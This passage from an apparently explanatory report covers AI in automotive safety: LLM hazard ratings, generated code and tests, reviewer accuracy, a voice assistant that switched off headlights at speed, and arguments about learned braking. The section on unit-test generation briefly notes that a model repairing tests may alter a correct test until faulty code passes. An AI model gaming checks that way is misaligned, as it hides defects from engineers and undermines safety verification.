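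With these examples, every model named the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the chain of events from the malfunction to the crash. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible hazard descriptions, but the low scores suggest that these descriptions are often wrong.

The ASIL ratings were poor as well. The best macro-F1 score was 0.261 out of 1. This measure gives every rating equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

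The most dangerous error is to rate a hazard QM when it needs an ASIL, because the strict safety requirements then no longer apply. Across all models, this happened in 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. The same change raised one model's overall accuracy from 24% to 53%, probably because QM is the most common rating in the data. A team that chose its tool by accuracy could therefore pick one that more often drops a safety requirement.

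Many of the errors came from rating controllability. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose C1, which gives ASIL B, but the model's output was C3, which gives ASIL D. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds normally stops from that speed in about 24 metres, so the engineers' rating is reasonable. The model's error only wastes effort, but the opposite error, C1 instead of C3, would leave the function with too low an ASIL.

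A reviewer can correct a wrong rating more easily than notice a missing fact. In another case, the model described a collision on "a straight urban road" and left out that the road ran downhill and that the other car was 33 metres away. The scenario printed with this example doesn't mention the slope either, so the model may never have been given it. Still, a reviewer who reads only the model's fluent description has no reason to ask about a slope.

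Siddique calls this effect the "competence shadow". An AI draft suggests which kinds of hazard matter, and the engineer spends time checking the listed ones instead of looking for others. An engineer who does find another hazard may also doubt it because the AI didn't list it.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone finds 70 and an AI finds 50. If they work separately and their misses are independent, their merged lists contain 85. If the engineer instead starts from the AI's draft and finds only 30% of the 50 missing hazards, the total is 65, fewer than the engineer finds alone. To match the original 70, the engineer must find 40% of the hazards missing from the draft.

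These figures are invented, and Siddique's theory also relies on estimates, for example that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort verifying the AI's findings. No experiment with safety engineers has measured the effect. But it takes little extra effort for the engineer to write the first list and then ask the AI what is missing, which is one of the arrangements Siddique recommends.

An early experiment on emergency braking also found that the division of labour between people and AI matters. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT too unreliable without human intervention. They concluded that it may outperform human experts with careful design, although its analyses tended to be less comprehensive.

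Requirements documents raise similar problems. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) identifies typical shortcomings even in the AI-written engineering document that an automatic measure rated most similar to an expert's. AI can also look for faults in requirements that people have written. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a benchmark for this task, treats false alarms and misses separately. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time, but a missed ambiguity, such as a speed without a unit, can lead to the braking error described above.

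### Automotive code and tests

Compilers and other conventional programs can check code automatically, but how useful this is depends on what they check. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 822 functions that engineers at the car supplier AUMOVIO had already written for production. The models received each function's interface, documentation and requirements. Simple pattern checks then counted violations of rules inspired by two industry standards, MISRA and AUTOSAR. The table gives the average number of violations per function for C and C++.

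| Who wrote the code | Coding rules, C | Architecture rules, C | Coding rules, C++ | Architecture rules, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |

The models' C code does better than the engineers' in the pattern checks, but Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that it is safer. The models validate the input data in every function, and the pattern checks count this in their favour. Engineers often omit this validation because another part of the program has already done it, which a pattern check cannot detect. The extra validation also takes up memory and makes the code's running time harder to predict. The study did not test whether any of the generated code worked.

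Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant for two weeks. One said its code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. More developers named code checking as their most-used function than any other, and they also ran it on code that people had written.

*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and Petrovic, 2025) tested language models on automotive code with three increasingly detailed prompts. Zinovyeva and colleagues summarise the result as high rates of syntax violations and conflicts with existing interfaces. Such errors are fairly harmless because a compiler rejects most of them, but it accepts code that uses a speed in the wrong unit.

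*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports a much stricter test with two safety-critical modules from the truck maker Scania. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o write the modules. They then compiled the code, checked it against MISRA rules, checked how each module communicates with others, and ran a program that tries to prove mathematically that the code meets a formal specification.

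One module blocks the gearbox when shifting could make the engine run too fast. Sonnet and GPT-4o each wrote a version of it, and the verification program proved both correct. Sonnet's version passed every check, but GPT-4o's version and the one written by Scania's engineers broke MISRA coding rules.

The other module warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. The program proved the engineers' version correct in about 8 seconds but did not finish checking any of the generated versions within 10 minutes. The researchers classed the generated code as not verified, which is the right default for a safety function, although the timeouts do not show that the code was wrong.

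Proving code correct takes a lot of work. The engineers' steering-fluid module has 88 lines of code and 271 lines of specifications, and a specialist needed about two weeks per module to write the specifications and verify the code. The written requirements were so poor that the researchers consulted the existing code to resolve ambiguities, which isn't possible for a new module. A proof also doesn't catch errors in the specification. If the specification has the wrong unit for speed, the program will prove that code with the same mistake is correct.

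Most companies rely on tests instead, and language models can write these too. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Xu, 2025) reviews 178 publications on tests for single functions. Generated tests may not run, may expect the wrong result or may find few faults. Many methods send error messages back to the model so that it can repair the test. This helps when the test is wrong, but if the fault is in the code, the model may change a correct test until the faulty code passes.

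### Does human review make offline use safe?

The usual defence of offline tools is that an engineer reviews everything before it reaches the car. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well such review works. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result, so it can serve as the expected answer in a test. The 86 programmers in the study each looked at ten short functions and judged whether the AI-written assertion for each was correct.

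The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about as well as by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In one example, a function returned the elements that two lists have in common, and the wrong assertion looked right because it failed only if an element appeared twice in the first list. Explanations written by the AI did not help overall, and poor explanations made the programmers more confident than no explanation.

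Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated assertions are wrong and reviewers perform as they did in this experiment. They would accept 666 of the 900 correct assertions and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall from 10% to about 7% among the accepted assertions, but the reviewers would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

The participants were Python programmers in an online survey, and professional reviewers of brake software may do better. But half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who rarely see an error probably check less carefully, as automation bias would predict. A company that wants to claim TD1 based on human review should plant errors in its own code and count how many its reviewers find.

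A second AI cannot be relied on to catch errors in code it reviews. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on five functions, each with one planted bug. The reviewers found a bug in between none and all of their attempts, depending on how much specialist knowledge it required. In one case, the reviewer criticized something else in all five attempts and declared the faulty code correct. Models from other companies showed the same pattern. Two models can miss the same errors, and neither can detect that a threshold should be 1.2 seconds rather than 2.1 unless it is given the requirement.

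AI comments may not help a human reviewer much either. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 developers, reviewers with ChatGPT's comments found significantly more minor issues, but there was no other significant difference in the issues found.

So human review alone does not make offline use safe, because on this evidence it lets errors through. The case for offline tools is much stronger when the expected results come from someone who has not seen the AI's output, or when a proof is possible.

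### Automatic labelling

Training a pedestrian detector can take millions of labelled images, and many developers use a large neural network in a data centre to label them. The chip maker Renesas argues that driver assistance and automated driving often involve safety goals, so the tools used to develop them need the same evaluation as any other tools.

If a tool labels 10 million images and engineers check 3,000 at random without finding a mistake, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the labels are wrong. That still allows almost 10,000 wrong labels. These may do little harm if they are scattered at random, but they may all concern the same thing, such as people pushing bicycles, as the woman who died in Tempe was doing.

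If 1 in 10,000 images shows a person with a bicycle, the data contains 1,000 such images, and the random sample has a 74% chance of containing none. The tool could mislabel all 1,000 without anyone noticing, and the car's network would learn to ignore people with bicycles. If the same tool also labelled the test images, ignoring these people would match the test labels, so the network would pass and the tool's error would stay hidden.

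Engineers can reduce this risk by having people label the test images, or by using another sensor such as lidar. They can also pick out rare scenes for checking. If 299 images of people with bicycles contain no labelling mistakes, at least 99% of the labels for this group are correct, with 95% confidence. But engineers can only pick out rare scenes they have thought of, so TD1 is hard to defend for automatic labelling. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no guidance on the labelling tool but covers the resulting data. Its published table of contents lists safety analysis, verification and validation of datasets as separate steps.

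The network's weights are even harder to check, because most networks have too many for engineers to analyse.

### Rebuilding learned knowledge as conventional software

Engineers can sometimes use what a network has learned without putting the network in the car. TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes how they can analyse a trained model, extract the relationship it found, add this to general engineering knowledge and develop new software from it. Once they have validated this knowledge, they can treat the result as class I, for which existing safety standards are sufficient.

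Suppose a network learns from test drives how many seconds before a collision the brakes must act. Engineers plot its outputs for many speeds and road surfaces and notice that the time equals the speed divided by twice the achievable deceleration, plus 0.3 seconds for the system to react. At 50 km/h on a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 m/s², this gives 1.2 seconds. At 30 km/h it gives 0.8 seconds. The engineers can derive this formula from physics, so they no longer have to trust the network. They put the formula into the car as one line of code, or as a lookup table for 20 speeds and 10 levels of deceleration, after checking all 200 entries of the table.

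A table copied from the network's answers would contain the network's mistakes too, so copying is not enough. The safety argument depends on the engineers understanding why the numbers are right. They also have to test values that fall between two entries.

The method works only when there are few inputs. A black-and-white image of just 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so nobody can replace a pedestrian detector with a table. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, is a readable alternative only while it is small. TR 5469 warns that such trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. With 20 questions in a row, a tree can have more than a million endings.

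When the method works, it can also reveal gaps in the training data. If all the test drives took place on dry roads, the network has no sound basis for its answers on wet roads. The formula gives 2.0 seconds for 50 km/h and a deceleration of 4 m/s², and engineers can check that on a test track.

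## Assistants and comfort features kept apart from safety functions

A voice assistant can get level D, the most lenient rating in TR 5469, even though, unlike a development tool, it runs in the car on every trip. The rating depends on what the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards calls "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Segregation keeps a crashed or overloaded assistant from disturbing the brakes, and behaviour control limits what a working assistant can make the rest of the car do.

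### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262 calls this kind of separation freedom from interference. It means that no failure in one element can spread to another and violate a safety requirement. If programs with different safety ratings (ASILs) share a computer and engineers cannot show freedom from interference, they have to develop all the programs to the highest of those ratings. A voice assistant that shares a computer with ASIL D brake software would then have to meet ASIL D too, which a large language model cannot do.

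The part of ISO 26262 on software describes three kinds of interference:

- **Memory:** A bug in the assistant overwrites data that belongs to another program. If it changes the braking threshold from 1.2 seconds to 0.2, the car brakes a second too late.
- **Timing:** The assistant takes up the processor when another program needs it. If it delays the braking software by 300 milliseconds at 50 km/h, the car travels 4 metres in that time, the whole margin in the earlier four-step example.
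- **Communication:** Messages get lost, arrive late, change on the way or come from the wrong sender. A faulty assistant could flood the network that carries the radar's messages.

Engineers have a standard countermeasure for each. Memory protection in the processor blocks a program from writing outside its own memory area. Fixed time slots guarantee the braking software processor time. A counter and a checksum in each message let the receiver detect missing or altered data, but the receiver must also respond safely, for example by switching off emergency braking and issuing a warning.

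The most thorough way to separate the assistant from safety functions is to give it its own processor. It then has its own memory and computing time, though it may still share a network and a power supply with the brakes.

A cheaper alternative is a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, each with its own memory and share of processor time. The brakes then depend on the hypervisor, so it has to meet their ASIL. The virtual computers can slow each other down through hardware they share, so engineers have to measure the braking software's running time while the assistant is under full load.

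A gateway connects two networks and forwards only certain messages. It can pass the car's speed from the brake network to the assistant and block everything in the other direction.

### Which commands an assistant may send

Drivers expect an assistant to open windows and switch on lights, so the manufacturer has to let some commands through. It can do this with a list of permitted commands. An invented example:

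| Command from the assistant | While parked | While driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reading lights on or off | Yes | Yes |
| Headlights on | Yes | Yes |
| Headlights off | Yes | No |
| Move the driver's seat | Yes | No |
| Switch off emergency braking | No | No |

The seat is on the list because a driver whose seat slides back at 100 km/h may no longer be able to reach the brake pedal. A comfort feature can therefore affect braking even if it has no connection to the brake electronics.

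With such a list, a language model can turn the driver's sentence into a command like "reading lights, off". A small conventional program then checks the command against the list and the car's speed. This program does not process the sentence, so neither the driver's phrasing nor a misreading by the model changes which commands it allows.

Without the list, separate processors and protected memory do not stop a mistaken command to switch off the headlights, because the command arrives complete, on time and from the expected sender. If it violates a safety requirement, it still breaks freedom from interference, because a failure in the assistant has spread to the lights. But an engineer who checks only memory, timing and communication will not find it.

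### The Lynk & Co crash

On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on an unlit highway in China asked a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric crossover, to turn off all the reading lights. The car turned off its headlights instead. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the system had processed the request as a command to turn off all the vehicle's lights.

The driver used another voice command to try to turn the headlights back on, but the system replied that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. The car then hit a barrier, which InsideEVs places in the median and Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, places on the right side of the road. A dashcam recorded the crash. Ismail says the occupants' condition is unclear, though they seem to be talking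 normally afterwards.

Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, confirmed the incident the next evening and apologised. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* reports that the company had already sent cars an over-the-air software update. Since then, drivers have been able to switch off a moving car's headlights only by hand.

Internet Info Agency argues that the Z20's centralised electronics did not sufficiently isolate permissions for safety-critical functions. This is the news site's analysis, not a finding by the manufacturer, but it fits the events. Speech recognition will always make some mistakes, and this one became dangerous because the car carried out the resulting command at speed. The danger was worse because voice control, after switching the lights off on a dark road, could not switch them on again, at least on this occasion.

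### Fixing the command or the recognition

Other cars had similar weaknesses. Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) describes tests in which "turn off all lights" also switched off the headlights of moving Zeekr cars and of the Deepal S05. Tesla's system told the driver to park first, and Xiaomi's required the car to be in Park. XPeng allowed the function only through shortcuts that owners had set up themselves.

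Ismail reports that most cars in these tests blocked a specific request to switch off the headlights, but some models allowed a vague request about "all lights". This suggests that the manufacturers had attached the block to certain requests instead of to the headlight command itself.

Lynk & Co's fix, as Mu Jun described it, restricts the command. According to Yicai's Chinese news report *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后* (2026), Zeekr instead changed how its system recognises vague requests, so that they no longer switch off the exterior lights by mistake. Zeekr also began checking functions that affect driving safety across all its models.

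Blocking the headlights-off command while the car is moving is a better fix than improving speech recognition. Yicai cites an industry estimate that 19.4 million cars in China had voice systems in 2025, about 85% of the market. Suppose each car's driver makes one request about lights a week, and one request in a million switches off the headlights on the road by mistake. That would affect about 19 cars a week. Better recognition that halved the errors would still leave about 10, while a working block would prevent them all, even if an update made recognition worse.

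The same applies to assistants based on large language models. Auto Connected Car News (2026) lists an updated Volvo XC40 with Google's Gemini, and SIEW's *Transforming Southeast Asia's EV Ecosystem with Next Generation Charging and Artificial Intelligence* reports that Zeekr uses its own AI model for voice interaction. A language model can handle far more ways of phrasing a request than older systems, so engineers can test a smaller share of those phrasings. The risk depends mainly on which commands the car accepts from the model, so a buyer can learn little about it from the model's name.

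Manufacturers' descriptions of those commands are not always reliable. Zeekr's customer service said that drivers could normally switch off the headlights by voice only in Park, although the tests had shown otherwise. Deepal's customer service replied that "actual operation takes precedence". A safety assessor would therefore have to try the commands, including vague ones, in a moving car on a test track.

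### Physical controls in the draft Chinese standard

The crash prompted calls for physical backups for safety-related controls, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had already proposed something similar in a draft mandatory standard published on 12 February, 13 days before the crash. The draft would replace GB 4094-2016, which covers the symbols for vehicle controls and warning lights.

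The draft requires physical controls for 19 functions, including turn signals, hazard lights, wipers and gear shifting, so that drivers can reach and use them without looking (Internet Info Agency, *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027*, 2026). The article cites simulated emergencies by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, in which switching on the hazard lights took 1.2 seconds with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. At 100 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in the shorter time and 131 metres in the longer.

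The start date for the rules on physical controls is uncertain. Chinese press reports from August give July 2027. But SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026), a summary of the consultation, says the rules would apply to new models only from the 13th month after the standard takes effect. That would be early 2028, given the proposed effective date of 1 January 2027. Models that already have approval would have until mid-2028. July 2027 is the proposed date for an automated driving standard in the same consultation, so the press may have confused the two, or the ministry may have changed its plan.

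A second draft deals with lights more directly. TMTPost's *多部门拟规范汽车采用虚拟操纵件替代传统物理按键的产品* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2026, the ministry and three other government bodies proposed requiring cars with touch controls for lights, wipers or defrosting to have physical ones too. Manufacturers would also have to assess how convenient, reliable and safe the touch controls are in different driving situations.

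A physical switch lets the driver quickly restore the lights, even when speech recognition fails. Yicai describes a driver in Hainan who repeatedly asked a car to close its sunroof in heavy rain and finally had to close it by hand. However, a switch does not stop an assistant from turning the lights off after a misunderstood request, so the car also needs the restriction that Lynk & Co added.

### The assistant's usage level before and after the fix

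The headlights first need a rating of their own. Losing them on an unlit highway can kill, so severity is S3. People spend less than a tenth of their driving time on such roads at night, so an analyst might choose E3 for exposure. If most drivers can still brake safely, controllability is C2. The three numbers add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. A controllability rating of C3 would raise the result to ASIL C.

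By the test for automated decisions, the assistant belonged at level A1, because one wrong output was enough to switch off the headlights and the driver had approved turning off only the reading lights. Before the update, a manufacturer might have put the assistant at level D, as an entertainment feature, or at level C, as something with only an indirect influence, but neither level fits.

After the update, level D is defensible for the headlights only if the block is outside the assistant's software. Otherwise, an error in the assistant could also bypass the block, and the assistant would stay at A1. The block is now a safety mechanism and inherits the ASIL of the headlights. The speed signal it relies on inherits the same ASIL, because if that signal sticks at zero, the block treats a moving car as parked.

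As Yicai describes it, Zeekr's fix makes the wrong command rarer but does not block it, so the assistant remains at A1. Engineers also have to repeat the analysis for every other safety-relevant function that an assistant can control, such as the wipers.

### When emergency braking has to act more often

Even an assistant or comfort feature that cannot send a single harmful command can cause crashes indirectly, by creating more situations in which the car needs emergency braking. The number of crashes that braking fails to prevent is:

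crashes = number of emergencies × share of emergencies in which braking fails

Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 15,000 km a year and need emergency braking once every 150,000 km, which makes 10,000 emergencies a year. If braking fails to prevent a crash in 10% of them, 1,000 crashes a year still happen. If the manufacturer then adds a learned route planner that saves time by using narrow streets full of parked cars, suppose emergencies become three times as frequent.

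| | Emergencies per year | Share in which braking fails | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the route planner | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| With the route planner | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| With the route planner, if emergencies are also harder | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 |

In the second row, the braking system works as well as before, so testing it alone would show no change. For crashes to return to 1,000, it could fail in only 3.3% of emergencies. The third row accounts for pedestrians who step out from between parked cars, leaving less time to brake.

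A manufacturer can detect the problem sooner by counting emergencies than by counting crashes. In 1.5 million km of test driving, it would expect about 10 emergencies without the route planner and 30 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It would expect 1 crash that braking fails to prevent without the planner and 3 with it, which could easily be due to chance.

A comfort feature can also make emergencies less frequent. A route planner that avoids streets near schools at closing time might halve the number of emergencies, and with it the number of crashes. TR 5469 puts AI at level C whether the feature makes emergencies more or less frequent.

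This makes level D harder to justify for a voice assistant, even one with its own processor and no access to the car's controls. If a long conversation distracts the driver, the car may need emergency braking more often, and the assistant then belongs at level C, which has stricter limits on learning during use and on class III AI. A manufacturer that claims level D should therefore show that drivers need emergency braking no more often when talking to the assistant than when driving in silence.

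## Arguments for restricting automated decisions, and the replies

A voice assistant is still useful if the car ignores every command that could affect safety. Emergency braking can't be restricted in this way, because it must be able to stop the car. Most of the arguments below come from engineers describing problems they want to solve, and few of these engineers call for a ban. Together, though, their points support the view that AI should advise the driver and not control the brakes.

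### No complete specification of a pedestrian

One argument starts from what it means to verify software:

1. Engineers verify software by comparing it with a specification that covers every possible input.
2. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian.
3. Engineers should verify any software that can brake a car by itself.
4. So software that recognises pedestrians should not be able to brake a car by itself.

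Drawing on earlier work, Salay and colleagues suggest that tasks such as recognising pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable". Rules capture only part of what people mean by "pedestrian", and examples have to supply the rest. But a training set can't replace a specification, because its labels give the right answer only for the images it contains, while a requirement such as "never brake harder than 0.2 g" covers every situation the car will meet. Training doesn't count as verification either, because the algorithm adjusts the model until it fits those same images.

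Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated what share of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 engineers could still use if the specification was missing, or if nobody could read the implementation. They gave "highly recommended" methods twice the weight of "recommended" ones. The table gives the averages over the four ASILs.

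| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable software | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

An older pedestrian detector with hand-written rules belongs in the upper row, and a network that imitates a known formula belongs in the lower row. A learned pedestrian detector has the problems in both rows.

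The main reply to this argument is that none of its premises are about AI. Conventional code has no complete specification for recognising a pedestrian either, so the argument would also forbid emergency braking that uses hand-written detection rules. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, an automated car passes a row of parked cars as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. If nobody has specified that the car must allow for people hidden from its sensors, it will drive too fast, whether its software was learned or written by hand. The main difference with learned software is that, to fix the problem, engineers also have to put such scenes into the training data and label the hidden areas.

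Salay and colleagues go further, arguing that tasks like this may require machine learning because people also need examples to grasp such categories. They propose conventional programming wherever a full specification is possible, and partial specifications elsewhere. Partial specifications can still be very useful. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and engineers could have prohibited this without defining what a pedestrian is.

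The argument therefore supports demanding every partial specification that engineers can write. It doesn't support a rule against AI in particular.

### Mistakes too rare to measure

The next argument is statistical:

1. Nobody should let software brake a car without good evidence that its dangerous mistakes are rare enough.
2. Test driving cannot provide this evidence in a realistic time.
3. For learned models, there is no other good evidence.
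4. So nobody should let learned models brake a car.

The second premise follows from the same kind of calculation as the test distance for false activations, with hours in place of kilometres. If dangerous mistakes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, that chance must be no more than 5%:

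e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/λ

The statistical rule of three requires 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous mistake to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A single mistake during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, and strictly speaking, a change to the software means starting again.

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour equals 10 FIT, the ASIL D limit mentioned earlier. ISO 26262 applies this limit to random hardware failures and sets no failure rate for software, so the 34 years are only an illustration. Braband and Schäbe do ask for 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours at SIL 4, the highest level in IEC 61508, if a manufacturer wants to rely only on experience in use.

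For hand-written software, ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to make errors rare and doesn't require anyone to measure how rare they are, as Salay and Czarnecki explain. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, cited by Nolte and colleagues, describes this in Bayesian terms. Rigorous development gives engineers a strong reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, so the tests only have to confirm or refute that expectation. Koopman argues that machine learning breaks this process. If he is right, far more of the evidence for safety has to come from tests. The third premise is therefore the one that matters, and the replies all offer evidence other than tests.

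Engineers can split the claim among components. Werling and colleagues, who call the attempt to prove safety by driving alone the "Approval Trap", describe a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, the estimate adds one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

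p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 90,000. Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters.

Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in those 1,000 encounters, engineers could only conclude from the rule of three that joint misses occur in fewer than 3 of 1,000 encounters, and that limit is about 270 times the estimate. They need separate evidence that the sensors don't fail together.

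They can also separate how often an emergency happens from how often the car handles it badly. If a car needs emergency braking once in 3,000 hours and misses 1 pedestrian in 90,000, it fails about once in 270 million hours, which meets the 10⁻⁸ target. This separation is harder to make for false activations, because a car can brake unnecessarily at any moment. The testing argument therefore applies more strongly to unwanted braking than to missed braking.

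Simulation combines such figures over thousands of variations in speed, distance and weather. Werling and colleagues feed measured sensor errors into a simulation and check which assumptions affect the result most. BMW used this approach to get its Level 3 traffic-jam system approved, so at least one regulator has accepted evidence beyond test driving. However, a simulation can only include hazards that somebody has thought of.

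Fleet data have the opposite strength, because customers drive into situations that nobody thought of. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days. To avoid exposing customers to dangerous mistakes, manufacturers can first install the software without connecting it to the brakes, and record when it would have braked. If it would have braked hard and the driver carried on without trouble, that was probably a false activation. This is a good way to measure false activations, which are the hardest error to rule out by other means, provided that manufacturers then connect the same version of the software.

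### Changed conditions and confident mistakes

Test results apply only to the conditions tested. Roads change afterwards, and a learned model's output may not show when an input is unfamiliar. The model could therefore become unsafe without anyone noticing, so its output alone should not trigger braking.

Salay and Czarnecki list drift away from the training data among the unsolved problems of learning from examples. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reached a harsher verdict after workshops with Swedish car industry experts. They accepted that neural networks can beat people at some classification tasks, but wrote that such networks will inevitably fail on some new inputs and that nobody could analyse when they would do so. They also concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep networks. ISO/PAS 8800 has since set out a process for trained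 models, but it does not make these failures predictable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and 30% of people on electric scooters. When the engineers collect their data, 1 in 10,000 people on the road rides a scooter, and the overall miss rate is 1.00%. A few years later, 1 in 50 rides one, and the miss rate has risen by more than half, to 1.58%, even though the software has not changed.

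Many classifiers can be confidently wrong because they compute a raw score for each category and then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If an unfamiliar object scores 6 for "vehicle", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "other", the usual formula (e⁶ divided by e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) gives 99% for "vehicle". This means only that "vehicle" scored much higher than the other categories, and the object may still resemble nothing in the training data.

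Slow change affects hand-written software too. A rule about the typical size and speed of a cyclist becomes outdated when electric scooters arrive. Nolte and colleagues propose monitoring cars in use, updating them when an assumption fails, and taking the whole fleet off the road in severe cases. However, they consider one related weakness specific to AI: a slight change in the input can greatly change the output.

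A Tesla case shows how monitoring works and how the manufacturer, not just the road, can change the conditions a system operates in. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed down for no apparent reason while cruise control or Autopilot was on. Many drivers reported this happening on sunny days with shadows on the road. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

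Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by the time it opened the case, and later counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but some of the decline may reflect fading publicity, since complaints also rose with press coverage and news of the investigation.

Monitoring addresses the concern about slow change fairly well, because a manufacturer can notice a trend and respond. It helps much less when the system makes a confident mistake about something the car encounters for the first time. The only protection then is another sensor or a supervisor that limits the mistake's effects.

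### Decisions nobody can explain

A further argument concerns what happens after a mistake:

1. When a car brakes wrongly, somebody must correct the cause and somebody must answer for the harm.
2. Both require an explanation of why the car braked.
3. Nobody can explain the output of a large neural network.
4. So a large neural network should not decide when a car brakes.

The third premise is roughly right. Nolte and colleagues note that the largest models have up to trillions of interacting parameters, far more than a person can follow. Salay and Czarnecki's figures show that this rules out most of the recommended verification methods. A reader can spot bad logic in a hand-written pedestrian detector, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like, but can't spot it by reading a list of weights. Researchers have methods for explaining single outputs afterwards, but such an explanation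 can sound plausible without identifying the real cause.

The second premise is weaker. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucsons and Santa Cruz pickups because emergency braking could activate too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* gives the cause as front camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect crashes. Hyundai didn't have to explain every activation to find that the system was too sensitive, and the remedy is a software update.

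A learned model is still harder to correct than hand-written code. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining a model, even on the same data, can change its internal structure. An update that stops a car from braking for shadows could make it miss people in dark clothing, so engineers have to repeat every test, not just those for shadows. A programmer who changes one threshold in hand-written code can usually work out which other cases it affects.

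Knowing the cause of a fault doesn't help until the cars have the fix. In April 2024, General Motors began notifying owners of 55,755 vehicles that emergency braking could activate unexpectedly. It had repaired 86% of them after one year and 93% after two, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026). About 3,800 vehicles still had the old version. Over-the-air updates can be faster, but this delay doesn't depend on whether the software is explainable.

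To assign responsibility, investigators often need to know which component was wrong and who designed or supervised it, but not why a network produced a particular number. The NTSB used the car's logs to determine the causes of the Tempe crash without explaining why the software switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle". Lawmakers can also decide in advance who must pay for harm, whatever its cause.

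Disputes are harder to settle when a car has no usable logs, as NHTSA's investigations of Honda and Volkswagen show. Both manufacturers suggested that some customers had not understood the system. Many of those customers said that dealers could not reproduce the braking, or had called it normal operation. Without logs, an owner can't show whether the car made a mistake or avoided a danger that the driver had missed. The same would be true of hand-written software, and a recording of what the sensors detected would settle most such disputes. The accountability argument is therefore a stronger case for mandatory logging than against automated decisions.

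### Braking for nothing

The remaining argument applies however the software works. If a warning system fails to warn, the driver is no worse off than in a car without one. But a car that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear endangers the people behind it, who were safe until then and did not choose the system. An automated action should therefore meet a higher standard than advice.

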